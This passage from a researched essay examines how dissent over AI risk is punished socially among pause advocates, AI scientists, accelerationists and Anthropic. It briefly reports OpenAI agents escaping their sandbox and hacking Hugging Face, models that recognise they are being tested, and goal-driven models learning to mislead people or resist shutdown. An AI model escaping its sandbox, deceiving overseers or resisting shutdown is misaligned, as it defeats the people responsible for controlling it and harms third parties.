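Shame could also lead to preference falsification. A researcher who privately thinks Anthropic does more good than harm might condemn it to keep their friends, and pause advocates would then overestimate how much support they have.

One reply to Elmore's farewell came from someone who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts. The donor agreed that some effective altruists were making catastrophe more likely by working on AI, but thought it was unfair to blame everyone and unwise to dismiss people like the donor. In another forum discussion, a supporter of grassroots campaigning told her that she was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets". Someone else there thought her antagonistic tone attracted people who were tired of the movement's professional manners. Both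 could be right, because she may attract some people while driving others away.

Elmore's call-outs have strained her relations with people who are at least as worried as she is. She accused the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of doom at about 70%, of gushing about Anthropic. As Shapira remembered it, Mowshowitz replied that the volume of criticism seemed high for someone in his role. Elmore said she had not expected him to take it so personally. She also said that a long conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky more or less ended their relationship. By her account, the only one in the interview, he compared her call-outs to executing prisoners of war and said he feared what she would do with power in his movement. She answered that she was only using words and that the people she criticised were not her prisoners.

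### Protest, violence and the standing of pause advocates

Other prominent figures were moving closer to Elmore's methods. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in Berkeley, and in March Soares and Elmore both spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Soares's appearance was still a change for MIRI, whose leaders had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. It also made it harder to dismiss the protesters as people who didn't understand the subject.

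Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Elmore told Shapira that the server belonged to PauseAI's global organisation, which is separate from hers. She said that the suspect had never finished signing up, and that moderators had warned him although he had not written anything violent. She also said that a critic of the movement had blamed PauseAI's rhetoric before knowing about the suspect's account, and that she then received some frightening comments. She argued that if warning people about AI can inspire violence, so can falsely telling them that she directed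 an attack.

People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media cheered it. Transformer argued that the movement needed more ordinary people, partly because political organising gives anger a peaceful outlet. The commentator Anton Leicht worried that a badly run popular movement could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

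Careful groups can also be blamed for what other groups do. One forum member criticised PauseAI because protesters had interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then learned that the protesters were from a different group, Stop AI. Elmore said she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal and disruptive things.

The protest probably made pause advocates more respectable among their peers, and the attack probably made some people warier of being seen with them. It is unclear which effect was larger, since nobody seems to have surveyed the safety community about pause advocates before and after the attack.

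By mid-2026 Elmore had moved to Washington, where PauseAI US now focuses on helping voters talk to their elected representatives. Members of Congress have little reason to care how EA Forum users rate her posts, so her former community has less power over her work than when she began.

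## AI scientists who became more worried

Holly Elmore already believed AI was dangerous when she broke with her community, but Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had to change their views more because they had spent their careers making AI more powerful. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind modern AI. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton began warning that AI could end in catastrophe, while LeCun still thought the danger was overblown. Some prominent figures have mocked the warnings, but no employer dismissed either man. In writing about his change of mind, Bengio has focused mainly on the pain of questioning his own work.

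### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, started his research career in 1986. For most of it he gave no thought to harmful uses of AI, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He explained how that changed in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

He knew the argument for AI risk years before he accepted it. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI, and followed its arguments "intellectually". But he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would benefit greatly long before then. He also thought it was hard to design safety measures for systems nobody could yet describe. He was glad other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make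 neural networks reason.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the computing power, the data and the length of training. He had also spent over two years on his own method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence.

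He also adopted Hinton's argument that superhuman AI would follow almost automatically, because computers can share what they learn much faster than people can. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a person would have to talk nonstop for six and a half years to pass on one gigabyte, which a fast network connection carries in about eight seconds. Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that he had been racing to build an AI agent that nobody knew how to control. That spring he signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

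He wrote that this was hard to accept because most people want to see their work as useful and themselves as good. He often thought about his grandson, who was 20 months old, and on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. He told Time that month that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb.

Some of the press coverage annoyed Bengio. In a May 2023 headline, the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and he wrote that he had never said so to anyone. Landymore quoted him telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost," in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*. Both the quote and his denial could be accurate if he felt lost about where AI was going but had not disowned his career.

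In a January 2026 interview with Goldman, Bengio said that people stop certain thoughts from arising when those thoughts threaten their sense of who they are. He said he had done this himself until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future. This happens earlier than preference falsification, because a person who avoids a thought has nothing to hide. The threat to his sense of who he was isn't quite a social cost, since Bengio could have felt it even if nobody had reacted, but it may still have affected what he said about AI for several years.

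His own account also supports a simpler explanation. If human-level AI had looked a century away in 2019, he had fair reason to leave the problem to others, and ChatGPT was new evidence. People who change their minds may remember their old view as denial when it was an ordinary mistake.

### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, and became a vice president and engineering fellow. He resigned in May 2023, aged 75, so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Models had improved faster than he expected, and he worried about what "bad actors" would do with them. He had not signed the open letter that Bengio signed.

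Hinton also said that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023). The founders of Mechanize have defended their company with a similar argument about technological determinism, but Hinton seems to find it less convincing than they do, since he called it an excuse.

Hinton had less to lose by leaving than most employees would. His job was part-time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, and at his age few people would have expected him to stay much longer. He left Google on good terms, calling it a "proper steward" of the technology, and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* mentions a tweet in which he said it had acted responsibly. He also didn't join a rival, the move that participants in experiments by Travaglino and colleagues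 judged most harshly. Still, one of the most famous scientists in the field thought he had to resign before he could speak freely, and a 30-year-old with the same worries and a mortgage would have had a stronger reason to keep quiet.

Hinton's regret has not faded. In November 2026 he said that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). He also warned of a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

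### The dispute with LeCun

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had been friends for more than thirty years when Bengio and Hinton began warning about AI, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Hinton and LeCun gave opposite accounts of the event. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that people used to dismiss rogue agents that talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Hinton also said that nobody gets a second chance if an AI takes over.

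LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He thought the agents did exactly what people had asked, and got out because OpenAI had done a horrible job of designing its sandboxes, the closed environments for testing AI. This is compatible with most of what Hinton said. A badly designed sandbox explains how the agents escaped in July, but the two men disagree about whether better engineering will remain enough as AI becomes more capable.

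LeCun was much ruder about other people. He called effective altruism "super toxic" and said "paranoia" leads its followers in AI labs to make poor decisions. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and "crazy", and said Amodei was "totally into" Open Philanthropy but was trying to distance himself from it. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. LeCun seems to keep his insults for people he connects with a movement he dislikes, whereas Hinton and Bengio came to their views as fellow scientists. That would fit the idea that group rivalry makes people harsher, though one interview is weak evidence.

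LeCun has interests of his own, though they don't show that he is wrong about the risk. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for a new company in June 2026. He also told Forlini that talk of extinction was bad for the AI industry.

### Other critics

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton in September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he told the journalist Ezra Klein, and he called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction unscientific. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk and had not predicted anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Hinton's estimate covers several decades, so the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute it.

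Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, was equally dismissive of Hinton's argument in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. As Jordan sees it, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, and that they could then run many copies and combine what the copies learn, making growth exponential. Jordan found none of these steps credible and called the argument science fiction.

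Most of that is criticism of an argument, which any scientist who makes a dramatic claim should expect. Jordan also complained that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people, which has little bearing on whether Hinton is right. Jordan was kinder about Bengio, because Bengio "does things that directly focus on safety".

Bengio objected to the "science fiction" label in his 2023 essay. He pointed out that spaceflight and nuclear power were once science fiction too, and thought ridiculing a view this way was no more scientific than being certain of doom. He mentioned heated arguments, in person and on "terribly polarizing" social media, but named no colleague who had treated him badly. He called those who disagreed with him rational colleagues who shared his values, and asked both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He was also not isolated,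 since he thanked 15 people at the end of the essay.

By autumn 2026, Jordan was the one who sounded isolated. He said that science fiction had its place in private conversation but did harm when it dominated public debate, and he described his summer as totally frustrating. A researcher who thinks the risk is small may now find it more awkward to say so than Bengio found it to say the opposite in 2023. These interviews can't establish that, but it would be worth asking younger researchers.

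### Jacob Coxon and less protected researchers

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had not won a famous prize when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he too had been making AI more powerful. He told Axios that he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing. He said that models that knew they were being tested, once science fiction, were now a daily part of the work. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He did not say how far his estimate of the risk had risen, so his case is better evidence about people changing their work than their estimates.

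Coxon's former colleagues were friendly in public. Evan Hubinger said Coxon was right, and others at the company called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but then published a plan to keep building, and it is easier to be gracious to a critic when the criticism changes nothing. These colleagues also shared Coxon's fears. Someone who gave the same warning at a company whose leaders find it absurd might get a colder response.

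Outsiders questioned Coxon's motives. Jordan said that young people who resign know they will attract attention, and that it lets them feel virtuous and important. He also said that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. This is half right about Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares but still owned shares in OpenAI. His posts accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he was criticising a company whose success would make him richer.

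According to Forlini, the Financial Times reported in September that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Forlini does not say how many. LeCun takes such distress as a sign of paranoia, but anyone who sincerely believed that their job might help to kill people would probably be distressed, whether or not the belief was correct.

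These reports leave out the people who would have the most to fear from their colleagues, such as a doctoral student whose supervisor thinks AI risk is nonsense. If that student lost a reference or a co-author, the supervisor would be unlikely to say why, and the student would be unlikely to write about it publicly.

### Lost jobs and new audiences

In these cases, only Hinton and Coxon left their jobs, and both did so by choice. Bengio doesn't mention losing a post, grant or collaborator in his essay. He kept his professorship, so his experience is a poor guide to what happens to people who don't have one.

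Their warnings about AI brought all three men new audiences. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, more than a year after he left Google. The prize was for his early work on neural networks, but his warnings evidently did not stop him getting it. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators in September 2026. Bengio testified to the US Senate in 2023 and that November took charge of an international scientific report on AI's capabilities and risks.

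Attention is unevenly shared, however. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024. That implies about six million views for Leike, and most people who quit over safety get far fewer. A researcher deciding whether to resign can't count on an audience to make up for the lost salary.

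Rewards also give people a reason to exaggerate. Jordan suspects people who resign of doing this. It is a weaker explanation for Bengio, who was alarmed before the money came. He also began his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

### Bengio's return to optimism

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that looks for safer ways to build AI. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on threats to humanity's survival. Seven months later he said in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem.

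Bengio's hopes rest on what he calls Scientist AI. Developers train today's leading models to pursue objectives, such as completing a task or pleasing a user, and such models can learn to mislead people or resist shutdown. Bengio wants to train a system that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions about how the world works. People could use it for research, or to check the actions of more autonomous AIs. He said he was now very confident that it was possible to build AI without hidden goals.

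Unlike LeCun, Bengio did not think the danger was small. He still expected ordinary AI agents to become less predictable as they grew more autonomous, and thought that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. He had become more hopeful that someone could prevent a catastrophe. That is a different claim from saying that the companies' present course is safe, though a p(doom) estimate would combine the two.

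Bengio admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risk shared his optimism. This made him a mild dissenter among the people he had joined in 2023, but he had some protection because Coefficient Giving was already funding the research that made him hopeful. The funding also gives him an interest in the conclusion, since LawZero needs donors to believe both that AI is dangerous and that his method could make it safe. By his own account of motivated thinking, he may not be the best judge of how much this affects him.

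In November 2026 Hinton also welcomed Anthropic's warnings about its own technology, according to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, though he still thought that AI could threaten mankind. Despite their difference in mood, he and Bengio had both signed a letter that October, along with about 400 other scientists, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

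## What dissent costs among accelerationists and techno-optimists

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had never belonged to the accelerationist movement, so they had no place in it to lose when they grew more worried about AI. A member who became more cautious would risk losing different things than someone leaving the Berkeley safety community. Accelerationists mostly know one another through X, investment and, since 2025, the US government. They probably depend on their movement for homes and close friends much less than people in the Berkeley community do.

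### A slogan, a few investors and the White House

Joining e/acc never took much more than adding "e/acc" to a display name. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, admitted that the movement's first announcement was partly a joke. Sympathisers included Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and many had nothing to do with AI. An informal Twitter poll found supporters split about evenly between left and right. They were united mainly by their dislike of AI safety, effective altruism and a wider mood of fear about technology. Someone who loses interest can remove the label from their profile, and friends may never notice.

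Investors have more power over members. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and Tan's Y Combinator, which backs very young start-ups, help decide which founders get money. A founder in San Francisco may have friends and a home that don't depend on anyone's view of AI, like the person with four separate circles in the earlier comparison. But if the founder's company will run out of cash in six months, the tie to an investor can matter more than the others combined.

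The movement also gained access to government when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House's AI and crypto "czar" and spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. Only a few techno-optimists have this access, and they could lose it by quarrelling with the wrong official.

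### Enemies, decels and doomers

In October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) gave this loose group something like a creed. Andreessen wrote, "We have enemies," and added that these were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". His list of techno-optimism's "patron saints" included Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder of e/acc, both listed before Adam Smith.

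Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as largely concerned with bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents. His distinction between people and ideas is hard to maintain alongside another passage, where he called preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. He also attributed his opponents' values to resentment and bitterness, which gives a reader little reason to listen to their arguments. But he invited them to change their minds and join, and he named free speech and free inquiry among the movement's values, so a techno-optimist with doubts could quote the manifesto in their own defence.

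That defence might not work on Andreessen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed him earlier that year, published a critical reply to the manifesto. Andreessen then permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Patel lost contact with one of the most powerful investors in technology, but other techno-optimists kept working with him, and Patel later invested in Mechanize. A founder raising a first round of funding would have had more to fear.

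Accelerationists call people they consider passive and overly cautious "decels", short for "decelerationists". "Doomer" is harsher, and they used it freely after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The founder Matt Parlmer told "doomer people" that "everybody is ready to bounce you out of polite sane person company". *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen reposted the thread. Verdon's account advised readers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". The board had not yet explained publicly why it fired Altman. These posts were about opponents, not dissenting members, but any founder who read them could see the danger of being mistaken for a doomer.

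Such mistakes are easy to make because the labels cover very different people. An accelerationist can call someone a decel for wanting to ban advanced AI forever or for wanting companies to test whether a model can help hackers. Even the founders, Verdon and Bayeslord, have said repeatedly that they support work to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord told followers to stop claiming otherwise, in a post that also said the "apocalyptoids" should lose. Nobody doubted which side the two founders were on, but a newcomer who praised alignment research in the same words might be met with more suspicion.

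An invented example shows how this can lose moderates their funding. Suppose 100 founders support a law that requires safety tests. Twenty of them want to halt AI, and the other 80 want only the tests. An investor who won't fund anyone who wants a halt can't tell the two groups apart, so the investor avoids all 100, and the 80 lose funding over a view they don't hold. If 60 of the 80 then stop mentioning the law, 40 open supporters remain. The investor's suspicion is now correct for half of the open supporters, up from a fifth, although nobody has changed their mind.

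Politicians can face a similar problem. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argued in April 2026 that accelerationists intended their election spending to create a "climate of fear" in which members of Congress would not touch AI regulation. Their committee, Leading the Future, singled out Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's AI safety law, which Leicht considered moderate. Leicht thought the attacks had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations, but accepted that Bores might still lose. Leicht saw "no money and only political risk" for a member of Congress who likes technology and also wants some rules. Leicht, however, wants accelerationists to compromise, and the committee's backers would presumably say they are opposing bad laws.

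### Dean Ball's views before the disputes

Dean Ball's case shows what can happen when an influential techno-optimist quarrels with powerful people on his own side. He spent five months in the White House in 2025, where he was, in the words of a Hoover Institution podcast host (2026), the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-wing think tank.

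Ball never fitted the slogans well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours he called himself a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" and said there were "two wolves" within him. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He thought an AI was unlikely to turn on humanity, though he didn't rule it out, and he worried more about a future in which AI made the economy much larger but left most people with little useful work. He also mocked the idea that society could rely on suing a terrorist who had used AI to start a pandemic.

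He still opposed most proposals to regulate AI because he feared that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement before anyone understood the problem. He had high expectations of the technology, but he was also seriously concerned about its effects and distrusted government control.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The first dispute was about how far the government may go to punish a company. Under the original contract, the Pentagon had to follow Anthropic's usage policy like any other customer. In January 2026 it asked instead to use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human in the loop. The Pentagon refused, and on 4 March it formally notified Anthropic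 that it considered the company a supply chain risk to national security, a step that Rosen (2026), in *Expert Comment*, called unprecedented against an American firm.

Ball had already condemned the plan. According to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, he accepted that the Pentagon could cancel its own contracts with Anthropic, but objected to the government barring other companies from doing business with the company, which he called "attempted corporate murder". He compared this to how China treats businesses, and pointed out that the United States had not given the same designation to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

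Ball was defending a private company against the state, as a free-market accelerationist might, and he said the decision contradicted Trump's own vision of letting AI thrive. He did not say that AI had turned out to be more dangerous than he thought. Most of the president's supporters applauded the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo, so Ball was dissenting from his political allies more than from techno-optimism. His think tank stood by him and published the opening of his essay, *Clawed* (2026), on its website.

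### The move to OpenAI

In June, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that would work on the company's policies for its most advanced models and on its internal governance. He told Axios that a company like OpenAI was a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape it (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would not always agree with him, "which is a good thing". Ball's colleagues at the Foundation for American Innovation called the move good news and said he would also stay on there (*Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026).

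Holly Elmore called Joe Carlsmith a sellout when he joined Anthropic. Techno-optimists have less reason to object to a job at an AI company, because most of them want such companies to succeed.

Ball was also criticising the government for restricting access to the newest models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted that month, Ball argued that companies have only a few months after a release to earn good margins before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them a lot. He added that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved customers. His new employer stood to gain from the faster deployment he was arguing for.

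### The July attack

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a lower price. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let other people run a model on their own computers. According to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, Ball argued in a post the next day that if the United States promoted open-weight models, investors would put less money into the most advanced models.

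He also expected the government to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. He thought federal agencies would issue informal guidance to create fear, uncertainty and doubt, so that regulated companies would avoid the models (Weber and Renbarger, 2026, *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants*).

Readers disagreed about whether this was a forecast or a recommendation, and the post supports both readings. In a passage that X user onusoz (2026) copied, Ball wrote of a "happy middle ground" between too much regulatory risk and too little, which sounds like a recommendation. He then wrote that he assumed the government would "do some version of this", which sounds like a forecast.

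Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. The question was reasonable, since OpenAI would benefit if customers avoided its Chinese rivals. Sacks also called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" completely unacceptable. Ball replied that he had not been recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI".

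Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was much ruder. He wrote on X on 19 July that every industry has its "supreme village idiot", that Ball was the AI industry's, and that Ball overestimated his own IQ by about 40 points. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, they were arguing about restrictions on Chinese AI. Ball had said that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had blocked their employees from using it, and that this already sent a message to regulated companies. Michael answered that the restrictions came from a "democratic process" and were "not some Deep State scheme". Ball, OpenAI and the Pentagon did not immediately respond to Axios.

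Ball had recently worked for the same administration, but the insult may not be an example of the black sheep effect. The Pentagon had also made personal attacks during its fight with Anthropic, which was never part of the group. Michael may also have resented Ball's criticism in March, though he didn't mention it in the remarks Axios quoted. Other techno-optimists disagreed politely. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, praised an investor's case for letting the market decide, according to *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026).

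Ball kept his job, and on 20 August he launched his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which carried a note that it reflected only his own views. OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models eight days after his post about Kimi. Almost every other large AI company had already signed it, so the decision may have had little to do with him. The larger risk was to OpenAI, which Axios thought officials could scrutinise more closely because of the quarrel. A company that needs the government's goodwill has a reason to keep its staff quiet even if nobody there disagrees with them.

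By this stage both sides were claiming to be the true accelerationists. Ball described open-weight AI as "decelerationist", and onusoz answered sarcastically that nothing speeds up progress like "crony capitalist cartels". More than 200 start-ups and investors formed an alliance that opposed any ban on the Chinese models. The head of the software company Hex said there was "zero sympathy" for OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on regulation and open models. The argument was between people who sold expensive AI and people who bought it, and their views on how dangerous AI was had little to do with which side they took.

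### When the administration became more cautious

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to test new models for safety and share the results. But by May 2026, Trump's officials were considering a formal government review of powerful models before release.

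Platformer attributes the change mainly to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that officials thought it threatened national security. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the new attitude a "mild panic" and wrote of accelerationists' "declining influence".

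Some commentators enjoyed the accelerationists' discomfort. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied "decel", the movement's favourite insult, to the president it had helped to elect.

Sacks, who had left the czar's job that spring but still co-chaired a presidential council on science and technology, objected without blaming Trump. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he praised the president's "pro-innovation" vision and said the danger was replacing it with "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Ball had also appealed to Trump's stated vision when he criticised the Pentagon. Both men may have been sincere, but this is also the safer way to object for anyone who wants to keep their influence with the president.

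### Who has moved toward caution

The officials who came to favour reviews come closest, in these events, to being defectors from acceleration. They are weak evidence about the social penalty for changing sides, however, because the administration changed course as a group. An official who voices worry about AI after the White House has done so risks much less than one who speaks first. Many of these officials were also reacting to a specific danger from hacking, and may still think that extinction is a fantasy.

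OpenAI has also changed its public position. In April 2026 it proposed large institutional changes to prepare society for advanced AI, which Leicht called a marked departure from its earlier stance. Leicht suspected the document might be a "fig leaf" for continued lobbying against regulation, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI has said the company is now "for something". Whether or not the change is sincere, we can learn little from a company's change of message about what an employee or a founder would lose by changing theirs alone.

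A much better test would be a founder or investor who publicly renounced acceleration when no president or employer was moving in the same direction. None of the people in the quarrels over Ball did this. If such people are rare, it may be because few accelerationists have changed their minds. Investors with a lot of money in AI have an obvious reason not to, and people who found the case for AI risk persuasive may never have become accelerationists.

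Fear could also keep accelerationists with doubts quiet. If so, founders who had sold their companies or no longer needed investors should be more willing to admit doubts than founders still raising money. Alternatively, people may leave without anyone minding. That seems the most likely explanation for casual supporters of e/acc, while fear is more plausible for a founder with one or two important backers.

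### Whether e/acc has faded

By 2026 some online commentators considered e/acc mostly dead, though they were going only on how rarely they saw it mentioned on X or heard it on technology podcasts. One explanation is that its supporters had little left to demand after Trump removed rules on AI. Another is that the label stopped being distinctive once nearly everyone agreed that AI was important. Worries about jobs and a flood of mediocre AI products may also have made unlimited optimism harder to sustain.

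Accelerationists still have political funding, though their slogan, "e/acc", has faded. Leicht thought in April that they were losing ground, yet Leading the Future had raised tens of millions of dollars for that year's elections. A supporter can probably now drop "e/acc" quietly from a profile without losing anything, but a founder who endorses a safety law may still have to explain it to an investor who helped fund the campaign against it.

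## Middle positions attacked from both sides

An AI company that supports a safety law can anger an accelerationist investor without satisfying a pause campaigner, who still sees it as building dangerous AI. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe while developing some of the world's most powerful models, is the most complete example. Writers who take a middle view have also drawn criticism, though much less anger.

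### A gap between two camps

On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10, 0 means accelerating AI as fast as possible and 10 means halting it. An accelerationist camp sits at 1 and a camp that wants a halt sits at 9, and each accepts anyone within 3 points of itself. A person at 5 is 4 points away from both, so both reject them.

The gap grows quickly if the camps become less tolerant. If people's opinions are spread evenly along the line, a tolerance of 3 points leaves 20% of them in the gap. With a tolerance of 2, the gap runs from 3 to 7 and contains 40%. With a tolerance of 4, the gap disappears and both camps accept the person at 5.

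A small change of mind can also leave someone more isolated than a large one. A safety researcher who moves from 8 to 5 loses one community without gaining another, while a colleague who moves from 8 to 4 can join the other side. The researcher at 5 could join the other side too by claiming to be at 4, or keep old friends by claiming to be at 6. Either lie is only one point from the truth, which makes preference falsification easy. If everyone in the gap did this, the middle would look empty even though a fifth of people privately belonged there.

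Real camps also care about a person's history. In experiments, the students and volunteers who judged defectors did not clearly come to like outsiders who joined their group, so the researcher who moves to 4 may be less welcome than the line implies.

### The White House and the pause advocates

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay arguing that companies were growing very powerful systems they did not fully understand. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" for trying to govern the whole country through California law, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

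Pause advocates had the opposite complaint. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quoted Liron Shapira, a podcaster and PauseAI US member, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but thought this made the company's mission hypocritical. He called Anthropic perhaps the biggest offender at "tractability washing", meaning that when a safety company decides to build AI, it makes the danger look manageable and gives everyone else permission to build it too. Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but wished that nobody was heading towards superintelligence.

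Sacks thought Anthropic's fear was a tactic, whereas Shapira thought it was real and that the company was acting against it. Albergotti disagreed with Sacks and judged that Clark and Dario Amodei weren't faking. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from rules about it. The best evidence is in the rules themselves. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back California's SB 53, a transparency law. Its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, which makes it poorly suited to keeping out start-ups.

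Amodei responded that people were making inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies, and stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that society should maximise AI's helpful uses and minimise its harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Sacks denied singling the company out, pointing out that the White House had just approved its Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had deliberately presented itself as the administration's enemy.

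### Sympathy during the Pentagon dispute

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until then Anthropic had been an unusually close partner of the government. According to Fudan University, Claude was the first frontier model authorised for classified US government networks.

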